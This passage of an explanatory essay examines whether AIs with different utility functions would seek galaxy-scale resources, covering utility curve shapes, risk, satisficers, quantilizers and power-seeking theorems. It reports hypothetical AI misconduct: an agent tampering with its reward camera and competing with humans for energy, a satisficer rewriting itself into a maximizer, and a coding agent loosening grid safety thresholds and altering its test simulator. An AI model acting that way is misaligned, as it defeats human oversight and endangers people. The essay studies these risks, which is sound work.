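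A very patient AI could tolerate long communication delays. A signal takes 326 million years to cross the supercluster that Sandberg and colleagues consider, but if matter lasts 10³⁴ years, there is time for about 10²⁵ crossings.

The cosmic horizon is a firmer limit. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagine machines that fly out at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Because this is a round trip, they can collect energy only from within half the distance to the horizon, which is an eighth of the volume. The expansion of space stretches the returning radiation, which loses seven eighths of its energy on average. That leaves 1/64 of the energy in matter within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, though a correction for how space is expanding now would roughly double this figure. Dividing the uncorrected figure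 by Landauer's minimum at the final temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future. Strictly, this limits only erasure, though Krauss and Starkman present it as a limit on all information processing.

The machines could also do their computing on site and send home only the results. Krauss and Starkman find that this yields about a sixth as much, because each outpost must transmit its results before it loses contact. Their formula gives an outpost a quarter of the way to the horizon about 15 billion years to work, and one halfway there no time.

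Sandberg and colleagues infer that an AI whose goal requires its parts to stay in contact would gain little by settling galaxies beyond the largest cluster that gravity can hold together. It might still bring back matter from them. They calculate that a supercluster could bring in up to 2,700 times its own mass from outside if dark matter and thin gas can power the journey, and roughly a hundredth of that if they can't. Such a goal can therefore justify a very large expansion, but not to every reachable galaxy.

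Whether distant galaxies are useful for a goal can depend on how the goal is worded. Bostrom's AI that calculates digits of pi could assign a different stretch of digits to each galaxy if digits count wherever they are. But if the goal is to have all the digits in one list, a galaxy that can never send its results back is useless to the AI.

### Tasks that can be finished

Some tasks are finished once the AI finds an answer. The usual example is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an AI that is given this task and turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, wiping out humanity in the process. In other versions, it converts only the Earth. LessWrong tentatively credits the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

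On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent program checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

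The search was also short. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's letter about the proof. The letter's timeline begins with a related OpenAI result on October 6 and ends with the finished argument on November 16. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing he used, but existing data centers were evidently enough.

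Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, takes the proof as a warning that superintelligent AI may be very close. The proof also suggests that a famously hard problem can be solved with far less matter than the scenario supposes. A good idea can replace a great deal of hardware, and Alpöge's letter describes combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting.

Without such an idea, extra hardware may achieve surprisingly little. Suppose an AI tries to guess a password of 0s and 1s by checking every possibility. Each additional digit doubles the work, so using all 20 billion reachable galaxies instead of one would let the AI crack passwords only 34 digits longer, even if results could be sent back from every galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues' factor of 10³⁰ would add another 100 digits. If each guess required erasing one bit, Krauss and Starkman's limit for the entire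 future would be too low to try every 410-digit password.

Claude was helping a mathematician, so we can't tell from the episode what an AI whose only goal was the proof would have done. Such an AI wouldn't know in advance how much computing it needed or whether a proof existed, and more hardware might improve its chances. Once it had the proof, it could use another planet's worth of computers only to check the result again, which would matter only if it cared about a very small remaining chance of error.

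## Which goals never stop gaining from more resources

Physics limits what an AI could make from another galaxy, but the AI's goal determines whether it would want the result. To compare goals, let U(R) be the highest utility an AI could get from an amount of resources R. The slope of U(R) is the AI's marginal utility.

*All About Concave and Convex Agents* sorts agents by the shape of their utility curves. As resources increase, a concave curve flattens, a convex curve gets steeper, and a linear curve keeps the same slope. The shape also determines an agent's attitude to risk. Given a choice between one star for certain and a coin flip for two or none, a concave agent takes the certain star, a convex agent flips the coin, and a linear agent is indifferent.

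### From linear to satiable

With R counted in stars, the simplest resource-linear goal is

U(R) = R.

A paperclip maximizer can always use more resources to further its goal, and the same is true of an agent that follows certain moral theories. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of hedonistic utilitarianism, which values total happiness. Under that theory, one more happy mind adds as much value to a world of 10 billion happy minds as to a world of ten.

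Other goals flatten but have no ceiling. The standard example is

U(R) = ln(1 + R),

for which each doubling of a large stock of resources adds about the same amount of utility. The AI that guesses passwords of 0s and 1s has roughly this curve if it values each extra 0 or 1 equally, since each one doubles the work. It always gains from more stars, but very slowly. The square root of R also flattens without limit, though much less sharply.

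A bounded goal has a ceiling that more resources can approach but not pass, as in

U(R) = R / (1 + R).

An AI whose utility has a ceiling might get halfway there with one star and 99 percent of the way with 99 stars. Goals about a single outcome, such as curing a disease, are also bounded if the AI's utility is its chance of success, which can't exceed 100 percent.

A limited amount of resources satisfies a satiable goal completely or almost completely. If R* is the amount that is enough, the clearest case is

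U(R) = min(R, R*) / R*,

which rises in a straight line up to R* and is flat from then on. An AI that only wanted to build a house for everyone now alive would reach that point long before it had used up one planet.

In practice, a bounded goal can behave like a satiable one. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AIs to be cautious about resources, uses the bounded curve U(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. With α = 0.01, the AI reaches 98 percent of its utility limit at $394. Mathematically, utility keeps rising with wealth, but a computer using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would round it to exactly 1 for any fortune above about $3,750. The AI would then assign the same utility to $4,000 as to the resources of a galaxy.

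An agent's gains from extra resources should generally flatten somewhat, because it does its most valuable projects first and those run out. Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, suggests that most AI designs would have utility functions with considerably diminishing returns to resources. If so, Omohundro's drive to acquire resources would be general but weaker than it sounds.

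### Gambling a galaxy

Suppose an AI controls the Milky Way, taken as 10¹¹ stars. It can keep the galaxy, or stake it on a chance p of winning the whole reachable universe, which has 4 × 10²⁰ stars by Arbital's estimate. If it loses, it has nothing. It should gamble if

p × U(4 × 10²⁰) > U(10¹¹).

| Shape of goal | U(R) | Value of one more star | Lowest chance at which the AI gambles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
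| Linear | R | 1 | 2.5 in 10 billion |
| Square root | √R | about 1/(2√R) | 1.6 in 100,000 |
| Logarithmic | ln(1 + R) | about 1/(1 + R) | 53 percent |
| Bounded | R/(1 + R) | about 1/(1 + R)² | 99.999999999 percent |
| Satiable at one star | min(R, 1) | 0 | never gambles |

The linear agent accepts a gamble it will almost certainly lose, because the universe is worth 4 billion times as much to it as the galaxy it already has. For the logarithmic agent, U is about 25.3 with the galaxy and 47.4 with the universe, so winning is worth less than twice what it stakes. The bounded agent is already within a hundred-billionth of its maximum utility, so it refuses any gamble with more than a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of losing everything.

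These results depend on the scale at which each curve starts to flatten, which here is one star. The logarithmic agent would need an 82 percent chance if its formula counted grams instead of stars, but only a 3 percent chance if it counted galaxies.

The same is true of a ceiling. Write the bounded goal more generally as

U(R) = R / (K + R),

where K is the amount that gets the AI halfway. If K is 10²⁰ stars, the AI gambles its galaxy at odds of 1.25 in a billion, only five times as demanding as the linear agent. Salamon makes the same point with an AI that wants copies of a certain genome, up to n copies. If n is small, a guaranteed trillionth of the universe is plenty, and the AI prefers it to a 10 percent chance of everything. If filling the universe would take n copies, the AI prefers the 10 percent chance. So it tells us little that a goal has a ceiling unless we also know how far away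 the ceiling is.

If the rest of the universe were free and safe to take, the linear, logarithmic and bounded agents would all take it, because more resources always increase their utility. The satiable agent would be indifferent. An AI takes free resources if their marginal utility is positive, and the larger that marginal utility is, the more the AI will give up or risk to get them.

A probe uses very little material. Suppose the bounded agent with K = 1 holds one galaxy and considers sending a 15-tonne fusion probe to another of the same size. The probe's mass is 7.5 × 10⁻²⁷ of the Sun's, and giving it up lowers the AI's utility by about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹ units. The second galaxy would add 5 × 10⁻¹² units. The probe is therefore worth its material if it has better than about one chance in 7 × 10³⁶ of working, and counting the launch energy wouldn't change the conclusion. This supports Bostrom's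 claim that expansion could go on indefinitely even under steeply declining returns, provided it uses few resources. But for an agent near its maximum utility, risk matters far more than the resources used. The same AI would not launch the probe if doing so raised the risk of losing the first galaxy by more than five in a trillion.

### Agents that want more the more they have

Convex goals are less familiar. One example is that of an exponential agent, with U(R) = 2^R, whose utility doubles with every extra unit of resources. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests that an AI might come to have such a goal if it wanted its reward to be as large a number as possible and stored that number in its own memory. Each extra bit of memory would then double the largest number it could store.

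The essay illustrates the consequences with a story in which an exponential agent has taken over the Earth and is spreading through space, but one human remains in a townhouse with a bomb that can destroy the accessible universe. The agent's best plan for seizing the house has one chance in 80 billion of working. By the formula, room for 37 more bits would justify the attempt, so the agent attacks and loses everything.

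A commenter on the essay argues that convex agents would nearly always ruin themselves by gambling this way, so hardly any would survive to hold much power. This is plausible for an agent with rivals who will take its bets, but less convincing for a lone superintelligence. Another commenter notes that an agent usually needs someone to gamble against, and that an agent able to secure everything would have no more gambles to take.

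### Places, proportions and prohibitions

For some goals, it also matters where and when the AI can use its resources. A local goal concerns only what happens in one limited region of space. An AI with such a goal could use distant stars in place only for planning or protection, but it could bring their material into that region. Packing more than about 2,000 times the Sun's mass into a sphere the size of the Earth would produce a black hole, so an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible within that sphere would have to stop well short of that mass. An AI that wanted activity there to last could use more, by importing fuel for billions of years. Discounting the future similarly makes a goal local in time.

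Goals about averages and proportions can look modest. An AI that wants the average mind to be as happy as possible gains nothing by filling galaxies with minds of average happiness. It might do best to spend everything on one ecstatic mind. But suppose it wants as large a share as possible of all minds to be happy, and N unhappy minds exist that it can't help. If it creates M happy ones, the share is

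M / (N + M),

which is the bounded formula again, with N in place of K. When N is small, the AI soon runs out of reasons to create more minds. When N might be astronomically large, it has a reason to keep going through galaxy after galaxy. It also has an option that most other goals don't provide, which is to make N smaller.

Bostrom ran into this problem when he considered giving an AI a goal about the fraction of all superintelligences that build a particular data file, one that takes few resources to make. Other AIs that wanted to influence that AI could count for more in the fraction by copying themselves. He tried counting only superintelligences with independent origins, but then an AI would gain by preventing others from arising.

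Utility that measures a proportion can also rise linearly with resources over the whole range that matters. If an AI wants to turn the largest possible share of the reachable stars into paperclips, its utility is R/(4 × 10²⁰). This utility can't exceed 1, but the AI would gamble its galaxy at exactly the same odds as the ordinary paperclip maximizer.

A goal of preventing something everywhere can lead an AI to expand even if it doesn't want to build anything. Suppose an AI wants as little suffering as possible in the reachable universe. Each galaxy it watches over may let it prevent about the same amount of suffering, so its gains would grow in proportion to the number of galaxies, though it might need only one probe in each.

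If the AI's goal is that suffering never arise in any unwatched galaxy, each additional galaxy it watches is worth more than the one before. If each unwatched galaxy has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing suffering, the chance that all 20 billion galaxies counted by Ord stay free of it is about two in a billion when none are watched. Watching half of them raises the chance to 1 in 22,000, and watching 19 billion raises it to 37 percent. The last billion galaxies are therefore worth more to this AI than all the others together, even though its goal is bounded and is only to prevent something.

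### Goals about the agent's own actions

Utility functions can also score what an agent does instead of what the world is like, and then resources need not enter into them at all. Imagine a trader, A, who is superb at making money and indifferent to the law. A second agent works out what A would do in each situation and has this utility function:

- if A's move would be legal, 1 for making the same move and 0 for anything else;
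- if A's move would be illegal, 1 for making no trades and 0 for anything else.

The second agent trades as well as A wherever A would obey the law, and it maximizes its utility perfectly, but it doesn't value the money. We can describe almost any behavior as maximizing some utility function of this sort, even the behavior of a robot that only twitches. So we can't tell whether an AI will want the stars just from the fact that it maximizes a utility function.

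Whether a system seeks more resources depends on the options it can consider as well as its goals. Omohundro's chess machine would seek a spaceship because it can consider plans that go beyond the board. Existing chess programs beat every human player, but they choose only among legal moves and never consider acquiring more computers.

The trading example has gaps. No law forbids dismantling the Andromeda galaxy. If A would legally launch probes to get richer, the copying agent would launch them too, since it copies A's pursuit of wealth wherever the law allows it. The outcome also depends on how the scores combine over time. An AI that wanted the highest lifetime total would gain from every additional decision it made, and so from surviving for billions of years with enough fuel to keep going. An AI that judged each action separately would not have this reason to survive or stockpile fuel.

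Small differences in wording can determine whether a goal keeps gaining from more resources. An AI that wants never to lie can achieve this by staying silent, but one that wants as few lies as possible to be told by anyone has a reason to police every inhabited planet it can reach.

### Mixed goals

People have many goals at once, and an AI might too. If the parts simply add up, then at a large enough scale the AI behaves like its least satiable part. Take

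U(R) = 10⁶ × R/(1 + R) + 10⁻⁶ × R.

With one star, the AI gets half a million units from the bounded part and a millionth of a unit from the linear part, so anyone watching it would see no sign of the linear part. At a million stars, the two parts gain equally from one more star, and beyond that the linear part gains more. Once the AI has a galaxy, it will stake it on a chance of about 2.75 in a billion of getting the reachable universe. A purely linear agent would accept a chance only 11 times smaller.

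Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. This objection is weaker when one of the goals is linear, meaning that its value grows in proportion to the resources spent on it. With galaxies at stake, the other goals would restrain an AI only if they also grew in importance with the stakes or took priority over the linear goal. For example, an AI that compared plans first by whether they broke a promise, and by the number of paperclips only to settle ties, would not break a promise for any number of galaxies.

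Bostrom proposes a mixture in which the bounded part does grow. Leaving out a small extra term, his formula for positive U₁ is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂),

where U₁ might be the number of paperclips, U₂ is a goal that runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets its weight. Because the parts multiply, the AI will always give up the same fraction of its paperclips for a given improvement in U₂. With γ = 0.1 and 10¹¹ galaxies, it would trade away about 100 million galaxies to raise U₂ by one percentage point. (Bostrom gives a figure of a billion, which is ten times what his formula yields.) In the additive mixture above, one percentage point of the bounded goal's maximum is worth 10¹⁰ stars, a tenth of a galaxy, however much the AI owns. Multiplying gives the bounded goal lasting influence over what the AI does with its galaxies, but it does not reduce the AI's desire to have more of them.

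### The trouble with unbounded utility

Linear and logarithmic goals have no ceiling, and this causes a problem for expected utility that mathematicians have known about since 1713. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. The expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although three players in four win $4 or less. The idea of falling marginal utility began as a solution to this puzzle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. In 1728 Cramér proposed either that wealth beyond some point adds nothing or that its value grows as its square root, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm.

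An unbounded utility function can resolve the original St. Petersburg paradox, but the mathematician Karl Menger observed in 1934 that larger prizes bring the paradox back. For an agent with logarithmic utility, expected utility becomes infinite again if the prize is about e^(2ⁿ) stars when the first heads comes on toss n. Large enough prizes have the same effect for any unbounded utility function.

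The reachable universe is too small to supply such prizes. Even in the original game, with stars in place of dollars, it would run out of stars at the 69th toss. If the prizes stop there, the game is worth only about 69 stars to a linear agent. But an AI can't be certain that it has the physics right. If it gives any nonzero probability to a world in which the prizes keep growing, its expected utility is again infinite, because multiplying infinity by that probability still gives infinity.

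This affects more than coin games. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) considered an AI that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could generate. The AI's utility depends on what it perceives and has no upper limit, and a program can find perceptions that score above any given level. De Blanc proved that the expected utility of every plan is then either infinite or undefined. Short programs can produce extremely large numbers, so there are infinitely many hypotheses whose utility is large enough to outweigh their low probability, and each adds at least one unit to the expected utility sum. A paperclip maximizer of this kind could not calculate that converting galaxies into paperclips was better than doing nothing.

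De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this result. For example, an agent could consider fewer environments, or care about the world itself instead of its perceptions, though he suspects the proof might extend to some goals of the second kind. He thinks the simplest way may be to use a bounded utility function. The earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proved that, in a similar setting, a computable utility function has finite expected utilities only if it is bounded.

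*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function. Suppose an agent can always imagine a prize more than twice as good as the last, and it has a lottery with a ½ chance of nothing, a ¼ chance of the first prize, a ⅛ chance of the second, and so on. We then replace each outcome with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize up. The agent prefers each coin flip to the outcome it replaces. But together the replacements leave the chance of each prize unchanged, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself.

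The proof assumes that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, even when it has infinitely many parts. Some commenters would give up that assumption, or restrict agents to lotteries in which enormous prizes are sufficiently unlikely. According to the essay, the easiest thing to give up is unbounded utilities, although people don't get to choose what they care about.

Goals with a ceiling have a drawback too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that any way of ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or inconsistent. A reckless agent gives up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something good enough. A timid agent sometimes passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny additional risk, as the bounded agent does when it keeps its galaxy. The problem also arises for human planning. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the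 future*, argues that on our present evidence the expected value of humanity's future is undefined.

An infinite universe is a problem even for some bounded goals. If space already contains infinitely many paperclips, a linear agent's total is infinite whatever it does. If an agent's utility is a bounded function of that total, it is already at its maximum, and its actions can change its utility only if the universe is small. It would therefore plan as though the universe were small, however unlikely it thought that was. Both agents avoid the problem if they count only the paperclips within their reach.

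A working AI would have to cut these sums off somewhere, and its behavior might depend on where. Salamon describes an AI whose cutoff is far above anything the known universe can supply. If it gives strange physics a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and strange physics would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies of its favorite genome, that remote possibility outweighs everything it could do with ordinary galaxies, so it would put its effort into physics experiments. A thousand times as many stars would not improve its chances of success a thousandfold, so Salamon suspects that such an AI might be rather cautious about ordinary resources. A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* guesses that a few galaxies' worth of research would take it well past the point of diminishing returns.

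## Why a small goal might still call for large resources

Bostrom argues that an AI might take a whole galaxy even if it wants only a few paperclips or cares about only one planet. Such an AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded or that it will keep what it has, and extra resources could make it slightly more certain of both.

### Checking forever

Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, its expected utility is the probability that there are 32 and that each one meets the specifications. It can raise that probability by testing the clips and replacing any that fail. Then it can run a second batch of tests in case the first went wrong, and then a third. Each batch helps much less than the one before, but the AI keeps testing and acquiring resources to test with as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

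*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) gives the example of the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Even if the broom is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full, it will look for ways to use any spare resources to become more certain.

Bostrom claims that the AI could pursue unlimited resources if doing so had no relevant downside for it. That condition is hard to meet because the gains from checking shrink so fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having miscounted, and that each check catches nine mistakes out of ten. After 30 checks, the chance of an undetected mistake is 10⁻³³. Another check is worth making only if its chance of damaging a paperclip is less than about 10⁻³³, and picking up the clips to count them is surely riskier than that.

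Real doubts would not shrink so predictably, because repeated checks can share a fault. An AI with a corrupted memory might count its clips a thousand times and get the same wrong answer each time. It would need different kinds of checks, and some might take a lot of computing. Other doubts, such as whether the world is a simulation, might remain however many stars it used. So the AI could still have some reason to acquire resources, but probably a very weak one.

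A deadline can remove even that incentive. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips at noon today, no check after noon can change the outcome, and no other star is close enough to help before then. But many useful tasks are ongoing. An AI that has to supply 32 clips every day has a factory to protect, which gives it a reason to care about security.

### Guarding one planet, or one camera

Bostrom's other case is an AI with a local goal, such as one that concerns only its home planet. The AI uses distant resources to plan for the planet and defend it. He thinks it could keep acquiring resources indefinitely, because he expects acquiring them to keep getting easier.

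The security motive applies more widely than the planning motive, because any AI with something to lose has a reason to protect it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) applies this motive to reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. A summary in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, gives the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows the number to the AI, which receives it as its reward.

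Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the AI can't tell which it should maximize. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so from then on the AI tries to make sure the camera sees a 1 forever.

The reward can never exceed 1, but the AI would still seek more energy because it could always use more to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. Cohen and colleagues conclude that people would have to compete with it for every joule of usable energy on Earth, and would lose if advanced agents can gain that much power. The same reasoning would lead the AI to claim other stars if doing so made the camera any safer.

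The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Critics object that an AI trained with rewards need not be trying to get reward. A chess program, for example, could collect its rewards just by trying to win at chess. Cohen replies that this won't work for an AI that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another, because it must work out what produces reward in each game. Even if he is right, the argument shows only that the AI would want a secure camera, not how many stars it would need to secure it.

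Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, answer a closely related question: how many copies of itself does something need in order to last forever? If each copy has a probability μ of being destroyed in a given period, and the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all N of them at once is

μᴺ.

The number of copies has to keep growing, because if the yearly risk of losing them all stayed constant, the AI would eventually lose them all. But Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number only needs to grow with the logarithm of time. Suppose that each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction per year and that the AI promptly replaces any it loses. It starts with five copies and adds one each time its age increases a hundredfold. After 10³⁴ years it would have 22 copies, and the chance that it ever loses them all in the same year is about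 one in nine trillion.

Sandberg and Armstrong expect that, in practice, the main problem will become dangers that threaten every copy at once, such as a fault in the system that replaces lost copies. Beyond some point, extra copies would not help and could even add to the danger, for example by making a more tempting target for terrorists. Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that a drastic reduction in long-term risk "does not necessarily require enormous resources".

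An AI that cared about the Earth itself would have to protect the planet where it is, because it couldn't make a backup of the Earth as it could of itself or its paperclips. It would even have to protect the Earth from the Sun, which will eventually grow hot enough to boil the oceans. That could take a large share of the solar system's resources, though it is less clear how adding a billionth galaxy would help.

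### Whether "good enough" stays modest

Another way to limit an AI's use of resources might be to build one that doesn't maximize anything. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong describes one that values every paperclip equally and has a threshold of nine expected paperclips. It meets that threshold once it is 90 percent sure it has built ten, so it has no need to count them again.

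Armstrong argues that such an agent may not stay a satisficer if it can rewrite itself. For any utility function U,

E(U, given a maximizer of U) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer of U),

where E stands for expected value. This is because a maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan. For an AI that can easily modify itself, this may be the simpler option. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless their programming very reliably rules out this kind of move.

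A commenter on the essay gives an example in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself. Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, which raises her expectation to 9, so she turns herself into a maximizer before the toss.

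Usually, though, several plans will reach the threshold, and Armstrong's argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is one of them. The definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which plan it chooses. A satisficer that picked the most familiar acceptable plan might be quite safe, while one that picked at random might do almost anything.

Oddly, Armstrong's satisficer would also be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. Another commenter suggests giving the agent no credit for clips beyond the ninth, so that it rejects this gamble. But Armstrong points out that if the agent then maximizes expected utility, it is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It therefore has Bostrom's reason to keep checking.

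A satisficer could also stay as it is and build a maximizer to do the work. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if a very lazy person could create hardworking genies, that might be the laziest thing to do. Similarly, a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy. If the AI's goal is to have at least ten paperclips, a successor that makes ten trillion still meets it.

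How likely an AI is to delegate its goal to another AI depends on the task. An AI that wants ten paperclips could bend some wire, which is much easier than designing a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. It would be more likely to delegate if it had a hard problem, such as curing every disease, and no good plan of its own.

### Limiting how hard the AI searches

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a more precise way to make an AI settle for less, which the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor calls a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over actions, γ, which might reflect how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, as measured by γ. A 0.01-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 1 percent.

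A quantilizer can't choose any action more than 1/q times as often as γ would. If one person in a trillion would respond to an order for paperclips by launching self-copying probes, a 0.01-quantilizer would have at most a one in ten billion chance of doing so. For the same reason, its expected harm is at most 100 times that of drawing an action from γ directly. Taylor also showed that no other method achieves higher expected utility with the same guarantee.

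Quantilizers offer a possible answer to Armstrong and Yudkowsky. Building a maximizer may be an excellent way to satisfice, but a quantilizer would rarely do it if people rarely do. This protection depends on γ, the distribution of actions the quantilizer draws from. If γ were based on what the staff of a company racing to build superintelligence do, building a maximizer might be common in γ, and the quantilizer would then be more likely to do it.

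A quantilizer also becomes less safe as it becomes more capable. A 0.01-quantilizer based on human behavior is roughly as good as the best of a hundred human attempts, which might not be good enough to find a cure that thousands of researchers have missed. To find a plan that only one attempt in a billion would produce, q has to be around one in a billion, and then the limit on expected harm is a billion times the expected harm of γ.

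Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes 12 decisions separately can choose some sequences of actions a trillion times more often than they would occur under γ. In a comment on Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs, a co-author of the proposal says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further than Taylor and looks for designs that have no utility function.

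Designers could also give an AI a goal about its own actions, for example by training it to imitate people. Such a goal need not involve resources at all. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do. For example, a designer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing the steps.

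Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing almost any fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while an AI that acts at random will not. In one example, a coding agent manages a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that tests its code. It creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout without acquiring any resources. They also prove that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results, which supports the general idea behind quantilizers.

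### When expansion adds danger

Even an AI that does maximize expected utility might stay small if expansion brings dangers of its own. A distant colony might turn against it, for instance. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI has already achieved a modest goal and wants only to avoid losing what it has. If it holds R stars, its chance of failure is

a/R + dR,

where a/R is the danger that remains after it has used its stars for checking and defense, and d is the danger that each star adds. Expansion costs nothing else. The chance of failure is lowest when the danger removed by one more star equals the danger it adds, or a/R² = d, which gives

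R = √(a/d).

Let a be one in a million. The best size then depends on d:

| Danger added by each star (d) | Best size | Chance of failure at that size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 star | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 million stars | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 1 trillion stars | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 4 × 10²⁰ stars (the reachable universe) | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ |

If the danger d added by each star is one in a million, the AI stays at one star, because a second would remove a one-in-two-million danger and add a one-in-a-million danger. If d is 10⁻³⁰, the AI takes a trillion stars, about ten times as many as the Milky Way has, and leaves the rest of the universe alone.

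These sizes also depend on how quickly extra stars reduce the danger. With independent backup copies, the danger falls much faster than a/R. If every star after the first cut the remaining danger by 90%, the best size at d = 10⁻³⁰ would fall from a trillion stars to 25. If the danger fell only in proportion to 1/√R, the best size would rise to about 6 × 10¹⁵ stars.

Whatever the shape of the curve, expanding can't reduce the AI's chance of failure by more than the danger it faces at home. With one star, its defenses leave a danger of one in a million, so it would never launch a first probe if doing so carried a greater one-off risk. Bostrom's argument about modest goals therefore works only if expansion is almost free of risk as well as light on resources.

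A paperclip maximizer facing the same dangers would take far more stars, because expanding gains it output as well as security. If every star yields the same number of clips and failure means losing them all, its best size is 1/(2d) stars. With d at one in a million, it would take 500,000 stars and accept a 50 percent chance of losing everything, while the AI with the modest goal would stay at one.

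## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

The paperclip counter and the guarded camera are single examples, so they don't show what AIs with other goals would do. Since the mid-2010s, several researchers have tried to prove that agents with a wide range of goals would seek resources or power. Critics mostly accept the proofs but dispute what follows from them. How much the proofs imply about galaxies depends on each proof's assumptions about resources and the goals it includes.

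### Regions the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built the model closest to the question of expansion. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent shares out its resources among the regions and takes an action in each, and the resources it commits to a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce new ones, which go into a pool that the agent can spend anywhere. Space travel works like a purchase: nothing the agent does affects a distant region until it has paid the price of getting there. When the agent stops, its utility is

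U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same in every state.

Their main theorem concerns a region the agent doesn't care about. Suppose the agent can use the region in a way that yields new resources and also recovers whatever resources it used, as solar panels eventually return the energy it took to make them. Suppose also that the new resources would let the agent do better in the other regions than it ever could without them. Then every optimal plan takes something from the region. If the agent does care about the region, the result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

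A small version of their example has two regions, Home and Away, with four cells each. Home's cells all start at 0 and Away's all start at 1. The agent starts with no energy and wants as many 1s as possible at Home. Burning a cell yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the cell, and turning a 0 into a 1 takes one unit. If the agent leaves Away alone, it has to burn two of Home's cells to flip the other two, so it ends with two 1s there. Burning all of Away gives it enough energy to flip all four.

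Now suppose the agent also values Away, with each 1 there worth w and each 1 at Home worth 1. Leaving Away intact is worth 2 + 4w and burning it is worth 4, so the agent burns it whenever w is below ½, even though it places some value on Away.

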